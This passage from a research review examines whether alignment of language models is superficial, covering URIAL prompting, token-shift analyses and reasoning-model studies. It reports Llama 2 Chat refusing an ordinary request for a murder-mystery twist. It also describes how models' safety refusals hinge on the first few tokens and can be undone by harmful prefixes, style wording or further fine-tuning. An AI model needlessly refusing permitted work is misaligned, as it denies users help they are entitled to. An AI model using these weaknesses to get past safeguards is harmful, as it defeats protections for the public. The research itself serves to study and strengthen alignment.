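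Human judges agreed with the direction of these results but mostly saw no difference. Across 100 prompts, they called 71.1% of the Mistral comparisons ties, preferred URIAL in 20.0% and preferred the tuned model in 8.9%. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 75.1% ties, 16.5% for URIAL and 8.4% for the tuned model.

One of the paper's case studies shows how lenient GPT-4's ratings could be. A user asked for a twist for a murder mystery. Llama 2 70B Chat refused, saying that murder mysteries can harm people's emotions. The base model with URIAL offered ten twists, but the last six follow one formula, in which the killer turns out to be somebody the reader had taken for a corpse, victim, witness, suspect, red herring or minor character. GPT-4 gave this answer 5 out of 5 for depth and praised its ten unique ideas. The answer was certainly better than the refusal, but giving such a list the top score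 leaves little room to distinguish a decent answer from a very good one. The tuned models also ran with the system prompts their makers recommended, which Lin and colleagues acknowledge may make a model more cautious.

### A harder test on more base models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who also fine-tuned models on the longest Alpaca examples, tested URIAL on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). MT-Bench has 80 questions on subjects from creative writing to coding, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers from 1 to 10. Only 8% of the prompts in the original URIAL evaluation came from this benchmark.

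| Base model | First turn: URIAL / tuned | Second turn: URIAL / tuned | Average: URIAL / tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 | 4.83 / 6.53 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 | 7.11 / 7.20 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 | 6.67 / 6.85 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 | 6.27 / 7.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 / 8.29 | 4.65 / 7.42 | 5.75 / 7.86 |
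| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 | 6.40 / 8.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 / 8.27 | 5.31 / 7.73 | 6.13 / 8.00 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 / 8.78 | 7.14 / 8.25 | 7.71 / 8.52 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 | 6.50 / 8.99 |

The tuned version has the higher average in every row. URIAL scores higher on the first turn only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, the two models on which Lin and colleagues had reported that it beat fine-tuning. The new results show that the earlier ones were unusual rather than wrong. Careless use of the prompt probably doesn't explain URIAL's lower averages, because most of its scores come from the URIAL project's own code repository.

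Most of the shortfall is in the second turn. Across the nine pairs, the tuned models lead by an average of 0.84 points on the first question and 2.04 on the follow-up. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let the researchers use, falls from 7.96 to 5.04 between turns, while the tuned version does equally well on both. In a case study, Lin and colleagues had shown URIAL handling a four-turn conversation about a Bloody Mary, but they did not measure how often such conversations went wrong.

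The gap is especially wide for GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, but it doesn't simply grow with the strength of the base model. It is 0.81 points for Mixtral, a strong model, and 1.70 for Llama 2 7B, the weakest in the table. Better post-training may explain part of the pattern, since Meta's tuned 70B model improved from 7.20 to 8.74 between Llama 2 and Llama 3. With URIAL, however, Llama 3 70B scored lower than Llama 2 70B, which weakens Lin and colleagues' suggestion that URIAL is a fair way to compare base models. Zhao and colleagues think the best examples may differ between base models, and point out that Lin and colleagues chose URIAL's examples before the newer models existed.

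Scores by subject suggest that the prompt was failing for more than one reason. Llama 3 70B with URIAL scored 4.35 on coding and 3.80 on maths, compared with 7.85 and 7.35 for the tuned version, and post-training may well improve these skills. GPT-4's base version, by contrast, came closest to the tuned one in maths, at 5.98 against 6.80, and fell furthest behind in the humanities, at 5.93 against 9.95. A model that can nearly match its tuned version in maths presumably knows enough history and philosophy to answer an exam question, so the humanities gap looks more like a failure to keep behaving as an assistant. All these base models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones could respond to prompts differently, partly because the web now contains far more chatbot text for them to learn from.

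### Decoding settings

Zhao and colleagues then looked for the parts of the method that made it work. The first was the decoding settings. The URIAL code always picks the most probable token and applies a repetition penalty of 1.15, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely to reappear. MT-Bench normally sets the temperature by subject and uses no penalty. With the URIAL settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples, compared with 7.00 with the full prompt.

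The bare model's score depended heavily on temperature. With URIAL, the score was much less sensitive and dropped clearly only when the code sampled at temperature 1 from the entire vocabulary, including very unlikely tokens. The tuned model did about equally well under every setting. These results fit the hypothesis rather well. Helpful answers were already among the base model's most probable continuations, but random sampling often picked other continuations. Fine-tuning made good answers probable enough that the sampling method hardly mattered.

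The examples also improve the answers. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model, with a slightly weaker repetition penalty on the base models, so the template-only scores already reflect these settings. URIAL still raised Llama 2 7B from 2.90 to 4.33. Direct comparisons show a larger effect than MT-Bench does. GPT-4 may give a respectable grade to an answer from a base model without examples when it sees that answer alone, but a judge will rarely choose it over a polished one. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0, the Mistral base model won 2.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo without examples and 8.2% with URIAL.

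Han sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and didn't report a repetition penalty, so the 11.4% he measured without examples may understate what the base model could do.

### Rules, questions and answers

To separate the effects of the examples and the written rules, Zhao and colleagues ran Mistral 7B v0.2 with every subset of the three examples, with and without the rules. More examples improved the first-turn score, but the rules made no clear difference.

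That finding applies only to what MT-Bench measures. The version of URIAL that Zhao and colleagues print has different examples from the original, except for the one on renewable energy. Its rules ask for comprehensive, well-structured answers but never mention safety. The original rules were largely about safety, and Llama 2 70B became much safer when given those rules and one harmless example. Rules about structure may add little because the examples already show well-structured answers.

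Next, Zhao and colleagues paired the example questions with the wrong answers. Min and colleagues had earlier found that, in classification tasks, a model does nearly as well with randomly labeled examples, presumably because it uses the examples mainly to recognize the task and the possible answers. If URIAL worked the same way, mismatched answers in the right style should do little harm. The table shows first-turn scores with three examples.

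| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Wrong answers from the same subject | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Wrong answers from other subjects | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Three sample answers without their questions scored almost as well as three complete examples. Answers alone can't demonstrate how to respond to a request, but they do show how an assistant writes, and that seems to be most of what URIAL adds to the first turn.

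Prompts with mismatched question-answer pairs generally scored below prompts with no examples. They did the least harm when the wrong answer came from the same subject, such as a coding answer to a different coding question, which lowered Mistral's score by 0.28 points and did not lower Llama's. The models evidently use the relation between a question and its answer, and will copy a bad one. The harm can be severe with more examples. When Zhao and colleagues used six examples and moved each answer to the next question, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.13, close to the minimum of 1. It scored 7.81 with six correct pairs and 6.98 with the six answers alone. Style accounts for most of the gain from the first three examples, but not for all of the gain from the next three.

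### More examples and longer conversations

Newer models accept prompts long enough to hold dozens or hundreds of examples. Zhao and colleagues drew examples at random from SkillMix, a collection of 4,000 questions and answers generated by GPT-4 Turbo, and put up to 50 of them in Mistral's prompt and up to 250 in Llama 3.1 8B's. First-turn scores rose at first and levelled off between 10 and 30 examples. With more than 100, Llama's score fell slightly. Other researchers had found that adding more examples kept helping in tasks such as translation and summarization. Learning to answer like an assistant apparently takes less information than those tasks do, or at least the models can't extract much more from a longer prompt.

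On MT-Bench, choosing examples well was more efficient than adding more. The researchers tried 100 SkillMix examples one at a time as a fourth example in URIAL and kept the one with the best MT-Bench result. It raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and adding two more examples raised it only to 7.81. The tuned version scored 8.27. Because the researchers selected examples by their results on the test itself, some of the gain may not carry over to other questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the selected examples raised Llama from 7.3% with plain URIAL to between 8% and 9%, but ten random SkillMix examples raised it to 15.1%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the SkillMix answers and was also the AlpacaEval baseline, so examples in its style may have had an advantage there. Examples selected for Mistral 7B did not consistently help other base models.

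Adding more single-turn examples lowered the second-turn score, eventually below that of a base model with no examples. The prompt seems to cause part of this drop. When Zhao and colleagues gave URIAL to the tuned version of Mistral 7B v0.2, which handles conversations well, its second-turn score fell from 7.18 to 6.48. A prompt full of single exchanges apparently leads a model to treat each question separately.

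The obvious remedy is to show the model longer conversations, as Zhou and colleagues did when they added thirty dialogues to LIMA's training data. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o extend each of the three URIAL examples with a follow-up question and answer. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but Mistral's only from 5.55 to 5.68. A prompt that kept the URIAL examples as single exchanges and added three two-turn conversations based on SkillMix, with a line separating the two groups, worked better. Llama then scored 6.71, which closes a little over half of the gap to the tuned model's 7.73, and Mistral scored 6.31, which closes a little under half. Adding six conversations worked no better than adding three. LIMA improved more from its thirty dialogues, though on a different test.

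### The same examples as training data

Official tuned models are trained on enormous datasets, so comparing prompted base models with them can't show whether prompting makes worse use of the same examples than fine-tuning does. Zhao and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned the base models on the SkillMix examples they had used in prompts. For Mistral, the two methods gave nearly identical first-turn scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning continued to improve with more. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. Both methods did worse with examples from Evol-Instruct, an older and less carefully made dataset.

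Fine-tuning a base model on three examples works about as well as showing it the same examples in a prompt, which is good evidence that few examples are enough. It is surprising that the fine-tuning works at all, since the model might simply have memorized the examples. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged and still produces roughly the same performance, so most of that performance must have been in the base model already.

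Fine-tuning on single-turn examples improved the models' answers to follow-up questions, while prompting with single-turn examples made them worse. On these questions, Mistral fine-tuned on the full 4,000 examples almost matched its official tuned version. Fine-tuning seems to teach something more general than the pattern in the examples, perhaps a tendency to be helpful, while a prompted model sticks closely to the pattern it has just seen.

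Zhao and colleagues made a small measurement that points to a similar difference. For 25 SkillMix answers, they compared Mistral's next-token probabilities at each position with and without URIAL. The probabilities differed mainly for the first few tokens and then became almost the same. Once a good answer has begun, its opening already indicates what kind of text should follow, so the prompt adds little. Fine-tuning on only three examples changed the probabilities throughout the answer, and using more examples changed them further. Fine-tuned and prompted models can therefore get the same score but predict text differently.

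### Whether prompted answers have the same content

Scores can't tell whether a prompted base model gives the same answers as its tuned version or different ones of similar quality. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the answers themselves. They used 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, with 434 questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA. To compare two answers, they reduced each to a set of word stems, left out very common words, and calculated

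similarity(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of stems the answers share divided by the number that appear in either.

Lake and colleagues confirmed earlier findings that post-training makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. On the controversial questions, the average similarity between two answers was 0.17 for the Llama 2 base model, 0.23 with URIAL and 0.36 for Llama 2 Chat. They argue that post-training mostly gathers useful information and unpopular views into one answer rather than suppressing them. The base model's answers averaged 37 words and usually gave a yes or no, while Llama 2 Chat's averaged 412 words and presented both sides much more often. In terms they borrow from other research, the tuned model loses distributional pluralism (variety across repeated answers) and gains Overton pluralism (a range of reasonable views within a single answer).

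Lake and colleagues also checked whether the tuned model left out useful material. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base-model answer was and how much of its content Llama 2 Chat had covered. Answers with a lot of uncovered content were mostly unhelpful, such as a block of computer data. But GPT-4 is also a tuned model, and may rate an answer as helpful partly because it resembles what a tuned model would write. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which narrows the range of answers the base model produces. Their finding that tuning removes little of value is plausible for advice and debate questions, but the test could easily have missed an unusual answer that some readers would want.

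In the second half of the study, Lake and colleagues tried to make the base model reproduce Llama 2 Chat's answers. They took five samples from the base model and kept the one most similar to a given Llama 2 Chat answer. On the controversial questions, the similarity was 0.11 with no examples and 0.24 with URIAL. It rose to 0.26 when Llama 2 Chat's answers replaced the ones in the URIAL prompt. Using Llama 2 Chat's answers to other questions from the test set gave 0.27, whether they chose those questions at random or for their similarity. The highest figure, 0.31, came from a prompt that also included a GPT-4 summary of the answer the base model was supposed to match. On the LIMA questions, that method reached 0.33.

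Two Llama 2 Chat answers have an average similarity of 0.36 on the controversial questions and 0.34 on the LIMA ones. On this basis, Lake and colleagues conclude that a prompt can recover a tuned model's behaviour without fine-tuning. GPT-4's ratings partly support this conclusion. On a scale where 2 meant a match in both content and format, the base model's answers averaged 1.40 on the controversial questions and 1.73 on the LIMA ones.

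The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Because the summary supplies the points, the best results show that the base model can write them up as Llama 2 Chat would, not that it would choose them itself. The main comparison is also uneven, because it sets the base model's best attempt out of five against an average pair of tuned answers. On the controversial questions, the base model's average similarity with the summary was 0.25, well short of 0.36. Lake and colleagues reason that a capacity exists in a model if a prompt can elicit it consistently, but the best of five attempts is weak evidence of consistency.

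## What changes, token by token, between a base model and its tuned version

Comparing whole answers shows little about where a base model and its tuned version differ. Before designing URIAL, Lin and colleagues compared pairs of these models one token at a time, and they presented the results as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

The tuned model first answers a question by greedy decoding, so every token in the answer is its top choice. At each position in that answer, the base model receives the question and the preceding tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Lin and colleagues rank the vocabulary by these probabilities and call the rank of the tuned model's token its base rank. A token is unshifted if its base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3.

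For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens across 1,000 prompts were unshifted, 92.2% were in the base model's top three, and the other 7.8% were shifted. The researchers also compared Mistral 7B with Mistral 7B Instruct, and Llama 2 7B with Vicuna 7B, which was made by supervised fine-tuning alone. They put the shifted share at 5% to 7% across the three pairs, but their conclusion gives 5% to 8%, a range that includes the 7.8%.

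Most of the factual words were unshifted. In the paper's main example, the answer is the Chihuahua, and the base model ranks that word first, as it does most of the details of the dog's weight and length. The shifted tokens were largely stylistic. Some open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "glad"), some start a list ("Here", "1"), and others introduce warnings and refusals ("However", "Instead", "sorry", "cannot"). The fragment "Rem" also shifts often, because the tuned models often close with a sentence beginning "Remember".

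The two models also become more alike as an answer goes on. One of the measures here is the KL divergence, which for two sets of next-token probabilities P and Q is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × log( P(token) / Q(token) ).

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical, and large when tokens that are likely under P are very unlikely under Q. Averaged over the 1,000 prompts, it falls as the response goes on, while the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rises and can approach 1 near the end. The average base rank drops below 5 soon after the fifth token. Since most tokens rank first, even an average of 3 or 4 implies that a few rank very low.

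### What the agreement rate leaves out

At every position, the base model is given the tuned model's answer so far and predicts only the next token. By the hundredth token, the format, the outline and much of the reasoning are already set. High agreement at that point shows that the base model can continue a good answer, which is easier than producing one from scratch. When the base Llama 2 7B answered from a plain template, it scored far below the chat version in Lin and colleagues' own ratings.

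Lin and colleagues make the dependence on earlier text part of their case. They point out that the base model answers fluently once its response begins "Thank you for asking! The". This is a fair reply, because that opening contains no facts. It is weaker for tokens late in an answer, where the preceding text contains facts that the tuned model chose.

Small disagreements also compound. Suppose the base model's first choice matched the tuned model's with probability 0.777 at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of reproducing a 200-token answer would be

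0.777²⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻²².

The steps aren't independent, and agreement is higher later in the response. But even 99% agreement at every step would give only a 13% chance of an identical 200-token answer. This calculation is of limited use because an answer can be worded differently and be just as good. It does show that 77.7% shouldn't be read as the share of the tuned model's behaviour that the base model already has. Over 200 tokens, the base model's first choice would differ about 45 times, and any of those choices could change the rest of the answer.

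A token's rank also doesn't show how probable it is. The base model's top token might have a probability of 95% or 20%, and at 20%, random sampling will often pick a different token. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found that decoding settings mattered so much for an unprompted base model and so little for a tuned one.

Two models with little in common may still agree on many tokens, because much of any text is easy to predict, such as the end of a long word or the second half of a stock phrase. Lin and colleagues' three pairs don't show how often this happens, and a later application of their method suggests that the percentages mean little without that baseline. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data left 78.9% of tokens unshifted and 5.5% shifted. Those figures are close to Llama 2 Chat's, although the training was meant to improve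 reasoning, not to produce a polite assistant.

Finally, the count gives every token equal weight. "However" commits the rest of the sentence to some qualification, even though it looks like a stylistic word. After "I", the choice between "can" and "cannot" may decide whether the model helps with a dangerous request.

### Refusals and the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a tuned model's safety depends on such openings, using 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 to judge the responses. Llama 2 7B Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's tuned Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

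The corresponding base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the requests. When the researchers started each base model's response with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0% without any further training. The models had evidently learned in pretraining that text that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

Post-training seems to exploit this. Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the tuned and base models at each token of harmful answers written by another model, and found that it was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. Training had changed how a response was likely to start much more than what would follow a harmful start. Once a response was some way into harmful content, the tuned models continued it more than half the time. Further fine-tuning can quickly remove refusals, and it also changes the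 first few tokens most. The researchers call this problem shallow safety alignment.

For refusals, the hypothesis is largely right about these models. A small change to the opening of the response accounts for most of the difference, and the base model can write the rest. But it would be odd to call this change superficial in the sense of unimportant, because it separates a model that refuses most harmful requests from one that answers most of them.

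Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper. People who write example responses don't begin with harmful instructions and then change their minds. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own responses, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it would need to recover. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a formula for this effect. Let S be the probability that the model's whole response is acceptable. For a given prompt, a small change in the next-token probabilities changes S by approximately

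ΔS ≈ Σ P(prefix) × Σ P(acceptable | prefix, token) × ΔP(token | prefix).

The first sum runs over every possible beginning of a response, and the second over every possible next token. Every response starts from the empty prefix, so a change to the first token has full weight. A harmful opening that the model rarely writes has a weight near zero, so learning to recover from it barely improves S. Later tokens matter collectively, since the weights of all prefixes of a given length add up to one, but training would have to change the probabilities after many different prefixes to get the same effect as one change at the start.

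*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a related explanation. After the opening words of a refusal, the base model already gives high probability to the words that usually follow, so training has little error left to correct and its updates come almost entirely from the early tokens.

Developers can extend the change to later tokens. Qi and colleagues trained on examples that start badly and then turn into refusals, which increased the divergence from the base model at later tokens and made the refusals more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100. Across three models, the average rose from 3.3 with standard direct preference optimization to 9.0 with a staged version. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models to use their reasoning on safety prompts, reports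 that divergence stays high throughout the response on those prompts and low on general ones. Shallowness therefore looks like a result of common training recipes rather than a limit of post-training.

Tuned models may also represent more internally than their outputs show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal states distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones more clearly as the response grew longer. The signal was strong at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, but much weaker at the ordinary words of the response. A model can apparently represent that a response is harmful and still continue it.

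Style and refusal also overlap. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) looked for tokens that a Llama base model favoured more than a tuned one did after a harmful opening. Most were punctuation and formatting, and few were explicitly harmful words. This suggests that safety training works partly by changing general style, although post-training may not explain every difference because the two models came from slightly different Llama 3 releases.

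Learning a style can also weaken refusals. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) separated the harmful core of 2,134 test requests from any wording about the form of the answer. Of 36 tuned models, 32 complied more often when that wording was present. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples in one style, and it became less safe on harmful requests in the same style, probably because it had learned to associate that style with compliance. Adding a small amount of safety data in the matching style largely prevented this.

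### Changing only the output layer

Token ranks show where two models differ but not how deep in the network the difference lies. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this depth in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers that combine information across tokens and produce a list of numbers, h. A final output layer multiplies h by a matrix W to give each possible next token a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can acquire by changing W alone, so the model still computes the same h for a given text, and only the way it chooses the next token from h changes.

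They froze the rest of the base model and trained an adjustment ΔW to reproduce the tuned model's probabilities, a technique known as distillation. The new probabilities and the loss that training minimizes are

P_new = softmax( (W + ΔW) h ),

Loss = Σ KL( P_tuned ‖ P_new ),

where the sum runs over all token positions. Both models receive the same preceding text. Distillation suits this purpose better than fine-tuning on outside examples, because it aims to transfer only what the tuned model has learned.

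The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. GSM8K is the set of grade-school maths problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The harmful column shows the share of responses to 100 harmful requests that a GPT judge gave the worst possible score.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful responses | Truthful and informative on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.037 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
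| Base with the URIAL prompt | 0.049 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| LIMA-style fine-tuning | 0.058 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Base with new output layer | 0.140 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Official chat version | 0.230 | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The new output layer recovered all of the chat version's refusals on this test and nearly all of its improvement on TruthfulQA, but only about half of its improvement in maths. The refusal result agrees well with Qi and colleagues' finding, since a model that needs only a different opening to refuse shouldn't need deep changes.

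One maths problem shows what the new output layer could and couldn't do. A customer buys three kinds of pastry, priced by the dozen, and the total should be $694. The base model added the three prices and ignored the quantities. The chat version worked out each cost and added them correctly. With the new output layer, the base model also worked out the three costs correctly, but gave the sum as $894. The base model ranked 8 above the correct 6 for the first digit, and this one-token difference changes the answer, not just the style.

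Even so, some of the maths improvement may come from format. The grader took the last number in each response as the answer, and the base model's printed responses continue past the answer into explanations and hints. Learning to stop after the answer could raise the score without improving the model's arithmetic.

The comparison with URIAL and LIMA also favours the new output layer, because Chen and colleagues trained it on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing. The test questions were different, but the layer had still practised on maths problems and harmful requests of the same kinds. The new layer also recovered less of the maths improvement on Mistral and Qwen than on the two Llama models:

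| Base model | GSM8K: base | New output layer | Official tuned version | Share of improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 | 53% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.066 | 0.226 | 0.324 | 62% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.224 | 0.277 | 0.440 | 25% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.638 | 0.670 | 0.723 | 38% |

The paper's headline figure, that superficial knowledge accounts for 58% of the improvement in maths, is an average over only the two Llama models. Researchers also dispute whether training the output layer is a good measure of superficiality.

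LIMA-style fine-tuning made Llama 2 7B more harmful than the base model, raising its rate of harmful responses from 0.66 to 0.84. This is plausible, since LIMA's examples mostly teach a model to answer whatever it is asked, and very few show a refusal. A base model, by contrast, sometimes fails to help with a harmful request because it wanders off the subject. The result doesn't generalize well, since the rate barely moved on Llama 2 13B, from 0.80 to 0.82, and fell on Mistral and Qwen. But the Llama result does show that a model can learn the format of an assistant without learning to refuse.

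Chen and colleagues also found that the new output layer brought the base model's probabilities very close to the chat version's over roughly the first ten tokens, where the two had differed most. Later differences were already smaller, but the layer reproduced them less well. These later differences may be the ones that depend on calculation and context, so the decline that Lin and colleagues observed doesn't mean they are trivial.

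The shallow part of the change also transfers between models. In another experiment, the researchers trained a correction on the 7B base model, using only its highest logits and not its internal states. When they attached this correction to the 13B model, the rate of harmful responses fell from 0.80 to 0.00 and maths accuracy rose from 0.066 to 0.168. Because the correction worked on a model it was never trained on, it can't depend much on the details of either model's internal workings. The same kind of correction restored most of a chat model's refusals after further fine-tuning had removed them, cutting the rate of harmful responses from 0.96 to 0.08.

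### Whether the pattern holds for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, also differ from base models at relatively few tokens. But these differences don't fade in the same way, and they greatly affect whether the answer is right.

In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied Lin and colleagues' method to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. They compared it with three 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models: a base model, a model tuned to follow instructions, and a small reasoning model. The tokens that differed were often words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". The large model's rate of disagreement with the base and instruction-tuned models fell to about 0.2 early in the response, then rose to about 0.3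 and stayed there. Disagreement did not keep falling as the context grew, and Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is "not as superficial as instruction-following".

The large difference in size between the models weakens this comparison, but size alone can't explain the rebound. The small reasoning model, also with 1.5 billion parameters, agreed with the large one at a high rate throughout. Training on similar data probably explains more of the rebound.

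Disagreement was highest at the start of each sentence, at around 0.4, and dropped to about 0.15 within a few tokens. This fits a long response in which the reasoning model repeatedly selects a next step and then carries it out. When a large reasoning model began the sentences and a smaller model completed them, the combination kept between 86% and 100% of the large model's performance on four benchmarks.

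In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) avoided the main weakness of Lin and colleagues' method by following the base model's own responses. At each position, they measured how much a stronger reasoning model's predictions disagreed with the base model's. About 8% of tokens accounted for most of the disagreement, and the sharpest cases clustered around 5% of the way into the response. Words related to planning made up 1.9% of all tokens but 14.1% of those in the top 1% by disagreement. The base model was also uncertain at these positions.

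They then let the reasoning model choose the tokens at those positions, while the base model chose the rest. With this help at about 8% of positions, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters outperformed its own post-trained version. However, the reasoning model had 8 billion parameters, so its tokens reflected the advantages of a much larger model as well as those of post-training.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, removes that complication by comparing a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using either the SimpleRL recipe or the less restrictive DAPO. The next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 98% of positions under SimpleRL and more than 83% under DAPO. By Lin and colleagues' reasoning, so few noticeable changes should indicate that training changed the model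 only superficially.

The team tested whether the few changed positions mattered by swapping tokens during generation. In one test, the base model wrote the response, but the trained model chose the token wherever their probabilities differed enough. A second test reversed the roles. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of difficult math competition problems.

| Training recipe | Who writes, and who intervenes | Tokens actually changed per response | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
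|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base writes, trained intervenes | 3.9% (38 tokens) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained writes, base intervenes | 5% (29 tokens) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base writes, trained intervenes | 7.8% (280 tokens) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained writes, base intervenes | 10.1% (173 tokens) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Changing at most one token in ten was enough to create or destroy the whole improvement. The base model's tokens mostly looked reasonable, and a human reader would often have thought them interchangeable with the tokens they replaced. This is the clearest evidence that a change isn't necessarily superficial just because it affects few tokens or because those tokens look harmless.

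However, the experiment gives some support to the other half of the hypothesis. Even where the two models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. Reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of tokens that were already plausible. The team concludes that it steers the model towards lines of reasoning the base model could already follow. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the trained model contributed more than the 38 or 280 words it supplied. It also ran alongside the base model at every step, and comparing the two determined where to intervene. Most of mathematical skill may be knowing which of several plausible tokens will lead to a correct proof.

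The number of tokens that shift also depends on the kind of training. In the same paper, supervised fine-tuning changed the probabilities at many more positions than reinforcement learning did, and the changes occurred throughout the response. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found a similar contrast in 14-billion-parameter Qwen models. In its examples, supervised fine-tuning shifted 390 tokens on a reasoning question and 158 on another kind of question, including many unrelated to the task. Reinforcement learning shifted about 15 in each case, mostly words relevant to the task or its logic. The number of shifted tokens therefore doesn't by itself show how much a model has learned.

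Agreement falls only slightly on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation* (2026) sorted reasoning problems into five levels of difficulty and compared a base model with a reference model. The two models had the same top token 93.1% of the time on the easiest problems and 90.8% on the hardest. Over a response of 1,000 tokens, that difference amounts to about 23 more positions where their top tokens differ.

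## Instruction following from training that never teaches it

LIMA's training data and URIAL's prompt both pair requests with good answers, so a base model could in principle learn from them how to respond to requests. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on data that lacked parts of this information. The models still followed instructions, though not as well, an effect the researchers call implicit instruction tuning.

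They worked with two base models, Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. OLMo is weaker, but its developers did not intentionally include instruction data in its pretraining, whereas nobody outside Meta can check this for Llama 2. They compared each altered model with a copy of the same base model fine-tuned normally on LIMA's examples. AlpacaEval's automated judge picked the better response, with an adjustment for length, and a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. All models used greedy decoding, so a model could produce a good answer only if it ranked each token in that answer as the most probable next one.

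| Adaptation | Training examples | Llama 2 7B win rate | OLMo 7B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Grade-school maths | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 0 | 24.4% | not reported |

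The baseline in this table is fairly weak. Zhao and colleagues' LIMA-tuned Llama 2 7B rarely beat GPT-4 Turbo, so even matching the baseline would be a modest achievement.

### Responses without instructions

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimizes the average of −log P(response | instruction) over the training examples. Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction with an empty string and minimized

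−log P(response | empty string).

This method trains a model on good answers without the questions they answer. In a blog post about the paper, Hewitt recalls expecting a "nonsense model". He had been testing how much worse fine-tuning works when the instructions get worse, and included the case with no instructions to confirm that it would fail.

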